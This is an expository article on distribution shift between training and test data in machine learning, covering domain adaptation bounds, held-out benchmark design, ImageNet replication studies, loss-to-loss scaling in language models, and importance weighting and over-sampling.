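# The gap between training data and test data, and whether over-sampling or continued training closes it

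## Training data, test data and the gap between them

A machine-learning model learns from training data, and its developers evaluate it on a test set. For a language model, which is a program that predicts text, the training data is a very large body of writing called a corpus. The test set consists of questions or tasks with known answers that the model should not have seen in training. Scores usually fall as the training data and the test set grow less alike. To raise them, developers commonly include more data like the test's in the main training run (over-sampling) or train the model further on such data afterwards (continued training). Either method can raise a score, but what the higher score means depends on how closely the test resembles the added data.

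### Corpus, loss and accuracy

Few developers disclose what their models train on. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their main corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Web pages make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9% and mathematical web pages 2.6%. Such a corpus is a sample from the training distribution, which is all the text that the same crawlers, filters and mixing rules could have produced. The target distribution is the population on which the developers want the model to perform well, and the test set is a sample from it.

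Training works by lowering a number called the loss. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token that received a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one that received 0.1 costs 2.30. The loss on a text of N tokens is the average:

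L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the loss L on the corpus. Researchers also compute L on text outside the corpus to see how well the learning carries over. If the loss keeps falling on the training text but begins to rise on unseen text from the same source, the model is overfitting, which means it is learning the training examples themselves.

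Accuracy, a simpler measure, is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. It can stay the same while the loss improves. A model that raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 20% has learned something, but it still answers wrongly if another answer has a probability of 40%. Ettinger and colleagues therefore compared their small trial models by the loss on correct answers, because the accuracy of such models on mathematics and code may be no better than chance.

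### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. In this stage the model learns to predict general text. It used 90–95% of the computation for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Mid-training follows, with a smaller mixture of specialised and general data. For Olmo 3 it covered 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and question-answering. More than a quarter of the mixture was still web pages and PDFs, which the developers kept to avoid too abrupt a change. Fine-tuning is short and comes last, using a small dataset for a particular task or domain. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines the stages partly by size, with the pretraining data largest, the mid-training data smaller, and the final target dataset often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining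 data.

A finished model therefore has several training distributions, and a test can be far from one and near another, so anyone describing a gap has to say which training stage they mean. A model fine-tuned on school mathematics may be tested on a spreadsheet that looks nothing like its fine-tuning data, yet its pretraining corpus may have contained thousands of pages about spreadsheets.

### What kind of gap

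The domain gap is the difference between the training distribution and the target distribution. "Domain" is a loose word. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on unfamiliar data, uses it for collections of text that differ in topic or style, such as fiction, telephone calls and biomedical papers.

Measures of the gap do not always agree. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) compared four domains with text like the pretraining data of RoBERTa, an early language model that learned by filling in hidden words. News and Amazon reviews were close to that text when measured by overlap among the 10,000 most frequent words, while biomedical and computer science papers were far from it. RoBERTa's loss gave a different order. It was 1.08 on news, 1.32 on biomedical papers, 1.63 on computer science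 papers and 2.10 on reviews, compared with 1.19 on text like its pretraining data. Reviews were the hardest to predict even though they used familiar words. A high loss may reflect distance from the training data, but some text is also harder for any model to predict.

Two distributions can differ in how often an input occurs, in which answer is correct for that input, or in both. These differences correspond to the factors p(x) and p(y | x) in p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where x is an input, y is its correct answer and p(x, y) is the probability of meeting the pair.

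In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and test data, but the distribution of labels given an input, p(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons, which look different but are labeled by the same rule.

The training and test distributions may contain the same groups in different proportions. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) represents the training distribution as a mixture Σ αᵢpᵢ(x, y) and the test distribution as Σ βᵢpᵢ(x, y), where the groups pᵢ are the same and only their shares differ. Suppose that geometry makes up 10% of a training set and 40% of an examination. Each geometry problem could then count four times as much in training, a factor called its importance weight. When the groups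 are the possible answers, the difference is usually called label shift. This happens, for example, when a spam filter's users receive a higher proportion of spam than its training data contained.

The same input can have **different correct answers** in the training and test data. The words "it doesn't run" are a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara, so p(y | x) changes between the two domains. Most authors call this concept shift, but the 2022 review paper that supplies the example calls it label shift, so "label shift" can mean different things in different papers. The correct answer can also change over time, as when [a negative word becomes approving slang](#).

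The slang example comes from the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no learner can prepare for arbitrary changes of this sort, because nothing in the training data reveals them. Sometimes a label on the input, such as one marking a review as being about mascara, is enough to remove the contradiction.

A test can cover the same material as the training data but ask for answers in a different format. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train small language models on questions about what the people in a conversation believe. One model scored above 90% on questions with two possible answers, but showed no meaningful improvement on questions about the same conversations that asked for a list.

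Real gaps usually combine several of these. Another publisher's mathematics test may have new wording, more geometry and multiple-choice answers, and the overall fall in accuracy does not show how much each contributed.

### The two remedies

Over-sampling means showing the model some data more often than its natural share, usually by repeating it. Code made up about 1.5% of the text that Ettinger and colleagues had collected for pretraining, but 6.9% of what Olmo 3 trained on. They reached that share by increasing code from 137 billion tokens to 409 billion, or about three passes over the average file. Mathematical web pages went from 34 billion tokens to 152 billion. The team also ranked ordinary web pages by quality and repeated the best up to seven times.

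Continued training leaves the main run unchanged and adds another after it. For example, Gururangan and colleagues trained RoBERTa further with one pass over 2.68 million biomedical papers. When the added run uses the same prediction task as pretraining, it is called continued pretraining, and in its simplest form it uses only domain text. The risk is forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities as the model learns from new data. Developers can mix general text back in, which is called replay. Liu and colleagues treat mid-training and continued pretraining as points on one scale, with continued pretraining at the end with no general data.

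### Three kinds of unseen test

Suppose a developer trains a model on 900 of the 1,000 problems in a school mathematics book. The remaining 100 are held-out items, which come from the same source as the training problems but were not used in training. A good score on them could come from better arithmetic, but it could also come from patterns in the book, such as answers that are always whole numbers or a phrase that always signals subtraction. Some of the 100 may even be semantic duplicates, which are reworded training problems.

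A related test is a separately built test of the same skill, such as another publisher's test of the topics in a textbook. Patterns particular to the textbook no longer help there, unless both publishers share them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a related test for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, by writing new problems that matched its style and difficulty. They found accuracy up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several families of models scored lower at almost every size.

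A distant test differs from the training data in format or setting as well as in content. For example, the model might be given a spreadsheet of orders and asked for the total after a discount. The arithmetic is the same, but the model has to find the right cells and choose the operations itself. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the arithmetic but be unable to apply it to a spreadsheet. Success is ambiguous too, since the model may have acquired the ability in pretraining. The useful comparison is between the same model's results on all three tests before and after the added training.

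Saying that a model "generalises to unseen data" therefore means little without specifying the kind of unseen data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found that which of two models generalises better can depend on the test dataset. They fine-tuned models on 128 examples from SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. On new SNLI items, OPT 30B scored 96.1% and OLMo2 32B scored 98.0%. On a dataset called SciTail, OPT scored higher, with 76.8% to OLMo2's 60.7%. On PAWS, where simple word-matching fails, OLMo2 scored 69.6% and OPT scored 49.7%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

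The team also asked whether doing well on one unfamiliar dataset predicts doing well on another, after controlling for SNLI accuracy. The answer depended on the model and the pair of datasets. The experiment covered one task with very small training sets, so it does not show that transfer is always this erratic, but it is enough reason to distrust results from a single unfamiliar dataset.

### How different the held-out data should be

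In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues studied benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. They proposed that the more general a system is meant to be, the more its held-out set should differ from its training data. In the journal version (2025), they applied this principle to 33 benchmarks.

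| What the system is for | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution, such as US grade-school mathematics problems | New items from that distribution | 1 of 2 |
| One task, such as booking flights, under changing conditions | Items from a shifted distribution | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

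Only eight of the 33 passed, even though a stated intention to add a suitable set was enough to pass. Seventeen had no held-out set and no announced plan for one. By this rule, the last 100 problems in the book are a fair test for a model that will only solve that book's problems, but a developer who advertises a general assistant for office arithmetic needs a test much more like the spreadsheet.

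Kapoor and colleagues' main example is STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites and a few tools. STeP completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than twice the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written in rules for particular tasks, such as adding a fixed ending to the web address to reach a user's profile. That rule could still work for new tasks on the same sites but would break on an unfamiliar site. They argue that the score would therefore mislead anyone choosing an agent for the open web, though they do not blame the developers, who aimed to handle tasks known in advance.

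Holding out whole tasks does not expose every shortcut. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes shortcuts that exploit the way a benchmark presents its tasks. These shortcuts still work on the held-out tasks because they share that presentation. The proposed check is to also change how the held-out tasks are presented and measure how much of the gain remains.

Keeping the test set secret is not enough either. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks with public training puzzles and a private test set. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could beat the first two versions without seeing a private puzzle. The developer would have a model generate similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, repeating this millions of times. If the private puzzles come from the same distribution as the public ones, the training data will eventually include puzzles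 very similar to them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, believes that something like this has happened, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. This suggests that the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that training raised its score. The Foundation now advises designers to draw private test sets from outside the distribution of any public examples.

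## How the gap lowers performance

Training lowers a loss computed only on the training examples. Many parameter settings can fit those examples equally well but give different answers on inputs unlike them. A model's answers on such inputs therefore depend on factors such as its architecture, its random starting point, an earlier stage of training, or patterns that happened to work on the training examples.

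Models that do equally well on held-out training data can differ widely on data from a new source. In Camelyon17, a dataset of medical images, the task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. The test patches come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on this dataset in *Accuracy on the Line*. Models that scored 95% on held-out patches from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new hospital, so their held-out scores did not predict which of them would work there.

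A model can also do badly on a group because few of its training examples come from that group. The loss is an average over all the examples, so errors on a group that supplies 1% of them raise it very little. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic online comments and sorted the comments by demographic group, some of them small. Its accuracy was 92.2% on average but only 56.0% on the worst group.

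### An upper limit on the error

How bad can it get? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for classifiers that choose between two answers. They call the training distribution the source and write ε_S(h) for the share of new source items that a classifier h gets wrong. The target error, ε_T(h), is the same quantity for the target distribution. For every classifier h in a given class:

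ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the disagreement between two classifiers in this class can change from source items to target items. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs in the class, between a pair's disagreement rate on source items and its rate on target items. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source error and target error of the best single classifier for both domains.

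Suppose the trained classifier has a source error of 5%, the divergence term ½d is 10 percentage points, and λ is 2% because the best joint classifier errs on 1% of items in each domain. Two binary classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the trained and joint classifiers disagree on at most 5% + 1% = 6% of source items. On target items, their disagreement rate can be at most 10 points higher, or 16%. The joint classifier is wrong on 1% of target items, so the trained one is wrong on at most 17%. The proof follows the same steps with symbols in place of the numbers.

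Researchers can estimate d without any labeled data by training another classifier to tell source items from target items. If it separates them perfectly, ½d is 100 points. If it can only guess, ½d is zero, and if it errs on 45% of the items from each domain, ½d is 10 points. (Strictly, this classifier has to come from a somewhat richer class, made up of the disagreements between pairs of the original classifiers.)

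### Why the limit is loose, and what λ rules out

The separating classifier also often makes the limit useless in practice. A flexible text model can tell British from American reviews by their spelling, which pushes ½d towards 100 points, even though spelling has almost nothing to do with whether a reviewer liked the product. The divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers in the class, even if no training run would ever produce them.

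When d is estimated from m items from each domain, the theorem adds a correction of 4√((2v log 2m + log(2/δ))/m) to the error bound. Here v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a linear classifier with 999 features, v is 1,000. Even with 100,000 items from each domain and δ at 5%, the correction alone is about 198 percentage points. Since an error rate cannot exceed 100%, the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

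λ is more informative, because it identifies a case in which no amount of source data helps. Consider again the phrase "it doesn't run", a complaint about software and praise for mascara. Suppose that reviews consisting of just those words make up 10% of each domain. A model that sees only the words must give one answer to all of them, and it will be wrong on 10% of one domain or the other. λ is then at least 10%, and longer training cannot reduce it.

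Nobody can measure λ without labeled target data, so anyone who uses the bound has to assume λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues defend the assumption case by case. Email users receive different mail but mostly agree on what spam is, and parts of speech change little between genres. They also prove a version of the bound for training on both domains at once, where the divergence and λ matter less as the target data gets more weight.

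### The re-collected ImageNet test

The bound limits how far accuracy can fall, but researchers have to build new tests to measure the actual drop. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two collections of labeled images that the field had used for almost a decade. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded during a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same labeling task as before. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original images came from.

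Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where sampling error was only about one point. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Later models widened their advantage on the new tests. Each extra point on the original ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the original CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. These results are evidence against overuse of the old tests as the cause of the drop. Developers had compared so many models on the same images that some of the gains may have been particular to those images, but later models should then have lost more of their advantage on the new tests. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this check would miss a penalty that affected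 all models equally.

The researchers suspected that the new images were slightly harder than the originals, so they tested models on three versions of the new ImageNet test. All three had correct labels and drew on the same pool of photographs, but they differed in how many workers had confirmed each label. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version meant to match it and by 3.2 points on the version where at least 70% of workers had confirmed each image. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the version made up of the images with the most confirmations.

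The matching was flawed because as few as ten workers had judged each image, which made its confirmation rate a noisy estimate. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that raw Flickr images are less clear on average than images that had already passed ImageNet's filter, so a Flickr image's high rate is more likely to be due to luck. When they showed each image to 40 workers, the average rate was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they could explain all but 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the initial 11.7-point drop.

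The models did score lower on the new images, but most of the drop now has an ordinary explanation. The result also shows how hard it is to build a related test of equal difficulty, even with the original instructions. A difference of a few points between a benchmark and its replica, like some of those on the rewritten GSM8K problems, is weak evidence of overfitting unless someone has carefully compared their difficulty.

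### Drops in real applications

It is easier to control for difficulty by keeping the test the same and changing only the training data. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts wheat heads in photographs. It may do worse on North American fields than on the European fields it trained on, but the North American fields may be harder for any model. The fair comparison is with a model that also trained on some North American fields. They made this comparison where they had enough target data. Where they did not, they used held-out items from the training domains or the average over all groups as the baseline.

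| Task | What differs in the test | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wheat heads | Continent | 63.3 (same test, mixed training) | 49.6 |
| Land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 (same test, mixed training) | 32.3 |
| Identifying a genetic change from cell images | Laboratory batch | 39.8 (same test, mixed training) | 29.9 |
| Detecting tumours | Hospital | 93.2 (held-out items) | 70.3 |
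| Completing Python code | Code repository | 75.4 (held-out items) | 67.9 |

These percentages from Koh and colleagues overstate the usual effect because the team picked datasets with large drops. They left out others where the shift made little difference, including restaurant and business reviews by new users and object recognition for self-driving cars in new places. The mixed-training results are more generally useful. Models trained on both domains did well on both, so the two domains did not require contradictory answers. The main obstacle was therefore the missing training data, rather than the λ term in the bound.

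Three training methods designed for such shifts mostly failed to beat ordinary training. The exception was toxic comments, where a method that focuses on the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the average of 92.2%.

### Accuracy on old and new tests moves together

The steady ranking on ImageNet also appeared on tests that were not re-collected. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on held-out items against its accuracy on a shifted test. After they stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, the points usually fell close to a straight line. R², the share of variation the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the new ImageNet test and 0.984 for satellite images from later years.

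The line almost never matched the one that would represent equal accuracy on both tests. The theory allowed for a drop in accuracy, but gave no reason to expect one that was both large and predictable.

Recht and colleagues illustrate how this could happen, without claiming to have found the true cause. In their example, each model has a skill s, and each image has a difficulty drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, so a model's average accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). If σ is zero and μ rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a model with a skill of 1 falls from 84% to 69%, while that of a model with a skill of 2 falls from 98% to 93%. The models stay in the same order and the stronger one loses less, as happened with the real images.

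This account assumes that a model relies on the same skill for both the held-out test and the shifted test. Miller and colleagues found good support for this when they varied how they trained models on a single source. Changing a model's size, training it for longer, or using anywhere from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10's training images changed its scores on both tests, but the scores stayed on the same line relating one to the other. More data from the same source therefore improved the shifted-test score, but only as much as the gain on held-out items predicted.

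Training on data from another source sometimes moved models to a different line. Pretraining on ImageNet did so for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, but not for satellite images. The team guesses that ImageNet helps with unfamiliar cameras because it shows objects from many angles, but that this doesn't help with satellite images, which are all taken from above. ImageNet models tested on CIFAR-10 images without CIFAR-10 training also left the usual line, and their accuracy on the old and new tests was closer to equal. This suggests that part of the usual drop in accuracy comes from fitting the quirks of the training set.

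Accuracy on held-out items does not always predict accuracy on the shifted test. Camelyon17 showed no linear relation between the two, and adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on held-out items do worse on the shifted test.

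### Language models: loss on one dataset against loss on another

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) is the broadest study of this kind for language models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. For each checkpoint, they measured loss, not accuracy, on general text and on the correct answers to test questions. The tests included MMLU (a large set of exam questions), HellaSwag (which asks how an everyday scene continues), and several sets on school science and common sense.

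The two losses followed a curve called a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x is the loss on one dataset and L_y the loss on another. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models pretrained on a given corpus could reach on each dataset, and the fitted numbers K and κ set the steepness and bend of the curve. The formula worked even for tests where the model never did better than guessing, but it fit less well early in training, when losses were high.

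The team then changed one factor at a time, retrained, and checked whether the new checkpoints stayed on the old curve. They trained their own models, with up to about 420 million parameters, and also used public ones.

* **Pretraining data.** Switching between FineWeb-Edu (web pages chosen for educational value), C4 (general web pages) and a version of The Pile (a mix of sources such as papers, code and websites) moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicates from The Pile moved it slightly.
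* **Architecture.** Llama is a transformer, in which each token can draw directly on all earlier ones. Mamba instead carries forward a compressed running state. The two gave nearly the same curve.
* **Tokenizer.** The choice of how to cut text into tokens made a small difference. Some public models did depart from the curve, possibly because they use the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them.
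* **Size, context length and optimiser settings.** None of these moved the curve noticeably.

A direct comparison makes the effect of the data plain. These are the losses of the larger models after about 8 billion tokens, and lower is better:

| Model and pretraining corpus | General text (five corpora) | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
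| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| Mamba, The Pile | 3.41 | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.70 |
| Llama, The Pile | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same loss on general text, 3.58, but the FineWeb-Edu model scored much higher on the tests. The model trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on general text but no advantage on the tests. Much of FineWeb-Edu's lead came from MMLU, and the C4 model did slightly better on HellaSwag, so training on educational pages narrowed the gap for exam questions but not for every test.

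Data matters much more than architecture because the corpus determines which predictions a model practises, while a better architecture or a longer run mostly improves how well it learns all of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that different architectures may learn very similar internal representations from the same text. Their evidence on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters, is more limited than the headline result implies. They tested two optimisers but excluded most runs with one of them, Adam, because those runs failed to converge. This left different settings of AdamW, a close relative of Adam.

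### Confirmation and limits since then

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, tested six optimisers that differ much more. They trained models of 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters on FineWeb, a general web corpus, and compared losses across thousands of small batches of unseen text. If a new optimiser helped with some kinds of text and not others, the differences between batches would change, but they hardly did. For the small model, an optimiser called Muon gave a loss about 0.07 lower than Adam did on nearly every batch, easy or hard. The pattern also held under moderate changes to the architecture.

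Models trained on different data did not share the pattern of losses. Even with the same optimiser, models trained on scientific papers or computer code had high losses on different batches from those trained on FineWeb. A normal model and an extremely narrow one also did not share the pattern, and it did not hold on strings of random tokens. As training went on, the parameters and internal activations that different optimisers produced became less alike, although the pattern of losses stayed the same, which counts against the idea of shared representations.

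Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same regularity in accuracy. They compared two transformer designs that place normalization, a stabilising step, at different points. On several tasks that small models can handle, the two designs had similar accuracy when their pretraining loss was equal. They limit such comparisons to cases where the data stays fixed. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs that repeated their data and runs that used paraphrases of it also fell on a single curve for each task, for models from 14 million to 600 million parameters.

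A lower loss does not always mean a higher score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, accuracy was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or fell as the loss improved.

They also found that changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between training corpora. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, models trained on RedPajama looked better than models trained on C4 when the team compared them at the same loss on C4 text. When the team compared them at the same loss on computer code, the C4 models looked better. So a claim that one corpus gives better test performance "at the same loss" means little without specifying the text on which the loss was measured.

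The finding about architecture may not extend to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Llama, GPT and Mamba models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared were not of this kind. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites evidence that extra experts help memorisation more than reasoning, and that models with identical training loss can differ markedly in reasoning. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), the loss of mixture-of-experts models on test tasks loosely followed their loss on unseen text. But with at most a billion parameters active at a time, the models scored near chance on every task except HellaSwag, so the experiments could not show whether reasoning scores would follow too.

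## Over-sampling and reweighting: what they can correct

A training set may contain examples like those in the test data, but too few of them. A developer can then correct the proportions without collecting new data, by making some examples count more in training and others less.

### Importance weights

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira set out the standard correction in 2000. Let p(x, y) be the probability of an input and its answer in the training distribution, and q(x, y) the probability of the same pair in the target distribution. The importance weight is the ratio of the two:

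w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y)

Now multiply the loss on each example, ℓ(x, y), by its weight and average over the training distribution:

Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · ℓ(x, y) = Σ q(x, y) · ℓ(x, y)

The p terms cancel, leaving the average loss on the target distribution. The weighted average over training examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target loss. It can be too high or too low for any one training set, but the errors average to zero across all possible training sets.

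In the earlier example, geometry makes up 10% of the training data and 40% of the examination, so geometry problems have a weight of 4 and all others have a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If a model's loss is 2.0 on geometry and 0.5 on everything else, its unweighted training average is 0.65, while its examination average is 1.1. The weighted training average is 0.1 × 4 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.67 × 0.5, which is also 1.1.

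Nobody knows p and q for ordinary text, so developers must estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier, like the one used to estimate the divergence d, to distinguish the two distributions, using equal numbers of examples from each. If it gives an example an 80% chance of coming from the target, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

### Over-sampling is weighting by repetition

Counting an example's loss three times adds as much to the total loss as putting three copies of the example in the training set. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that this holds for any whole-number weights. If 100 of 1,000 training problems are geometry, including six copies of each makes 600 geometry problems alongside 900 others, which gives geometry the 40% share it has in the test data. Six is the ratio of the weight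 for geometry, 4, to the weight for the other problems, 0.67. The training runs will differ in detail, since six copies produce several small updates while a weight of six produces one large one, but both optimize the same weighted loss.

Both methods also fail when the test contains a kind of example that the training set lacks. If a fifth of the examination is trigonometry and the training set has none, then p is zero for those problems and the ratio is undefined. Whatever weights the developer chooses, the weighted average describes only the other four fifths of the examination. For the same reason, reweighting could not have supplied data from the hospital that was missing from the Camelyon17 training set.

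Over-sampling or reweighting can sometimes help when the correct answer for the same text differs between the training data and the test data. For example, giving mascara reviews more weight will push a model towards reading "it doesn't run" as praise, but only if the training set contains mascara reviews.

### The cost in variance

Large weights make the estimate noisier, because a few examples then decide most of it. Consider 10,000 training examples, of which 1% resemble the target, and a test in which half the items do. The 100 target-like examples get a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the other 9,900 get 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

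n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The weights add up to 10,000, so the numerator is 100 million. The squared weights add up to 100 × 2,500 + 9,900 × 0.255, or about 252,525. Dividing gives 396, so the weighted average is about five times as noisy as an ordinary average over 10,000 examples. The formula assumes that losses vary about equally in both groups.

Adding more general examples would hardly raise n_eff. Even with a million of them, it would stay below 400, because the same 100 target-like examples would still carry half of the total weight. Adding another 100 target-like examples instead would raise it to about 784. Repeating the original 100 cannot substitute for new ones, because the 9,900 copies needed to fill half of the training set (99 of each) would still contain only 100 different examples. How many copies a language model can use before it starts to overfit has to be determined separately,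 by experiment.

### How much weight the target data should get

Exact importance weights are the right choice only if the aim is an unbiased estimate. A developer may accept some bias in return for less noise. Ben-David and colleagues study this trade-off for a training set with two parts, one from the source and one from the target. The learner minimises a weighted sum of its error rates on the two parts:

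α × (error on the target examples) + (1 − α) × (error on the source examples)

An earlier paper by most of the same researchers, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, gives a limit on the result. Let m be the number of labeled examples and β the share of them that come from the target. Let ĥ be the classifier that the learner ends up with, and h* the best classifier in the class for the target. Then, except with a small probability δ:

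ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h*) + 2 √(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) · √((v log 2m − log δ)/2m) + 2(1 − α)(½d + λ)

The flexibility v, the divergence d and the joint error λ are the same as in the earlier bound. (Estimating d from a sample again adds a correction.)

The middle term is sampling noise, which is smallest when α equals β and every example counts equally. Its first square root contains the same factor as before, α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β). With β at 1% and α at one half, this factor is 25.25, so 10,000 examples are equivalent to 396 equally weighted ones. The last term is the penalty for learning from the wrong domain, which disappears when α is 1 and the learner ignores the source data.

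The best α therefore depends on how far apart the domains are, how many examples there are from each, and how flexible the class of classifiers is. It moves from β towards 1 as the domains get further apart and the target data more plentiful.

Blitzer and colleagues tested these predictions on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target domain and other products as the source. They trained linear classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and varied α. The measured error rose and fell with α roughly as a simplified version of the bound predicted. Error was higher with more distant sources, and the best α rose as clothing reviews were added.

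The simplified bound replaces the flexibility term with a constant C, the divergence with a measured distance ζ between 0 and 1, and λ with zero. It also implies that once the number of target examples exceeds C/ζ², the best α is 1 and no amount of source data is worth using. With C set to 1,600, that threshold is 3,130 clothing reviews when the source is DVD reviews (ζ = 0.715), and about 14,200 when the source is reviews of kitchen appliances, which are closer to clothing (ζ = 0.336). These numbers are only illustrative, since the researchers scaled the curves to compare their shapes.

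Over-sampling the target data until it makes up half of the training set amounts to choosing α = ½. The bound gives no general reason to choose that value.

### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

When a model cannot avoid errors, weighting the training examples changes what it learns and where it makes those errors. Blitzer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that guesses from people's height whether they are male or female. Suppose that women average 165 cm and men 178 cm, both with a standard deviation of 7 cm, and that 90% of the training examples are women. The best cut-off for that training set is about 180 cm, which misclassifies 60% of men. If the two groups get equal total weight, the best cut-off moves to 171.5 cm, which misclassifies 18% of each group.

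A large neural network can often fit every training example. Each example's loss is then close to zero and stays close to zero when multiplied by 50 or 0.5, so there are no errors left for reweighting to redistribute.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for this in practice. They trained networks for 1,000 passes over the data to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each and weights as lopsided as 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to that number. The result was the same when they mislabeled 5% of the training images.

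They also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the weights faded there too, but with the more extreme weights the predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Such fine-tuning usually ran for three or four.

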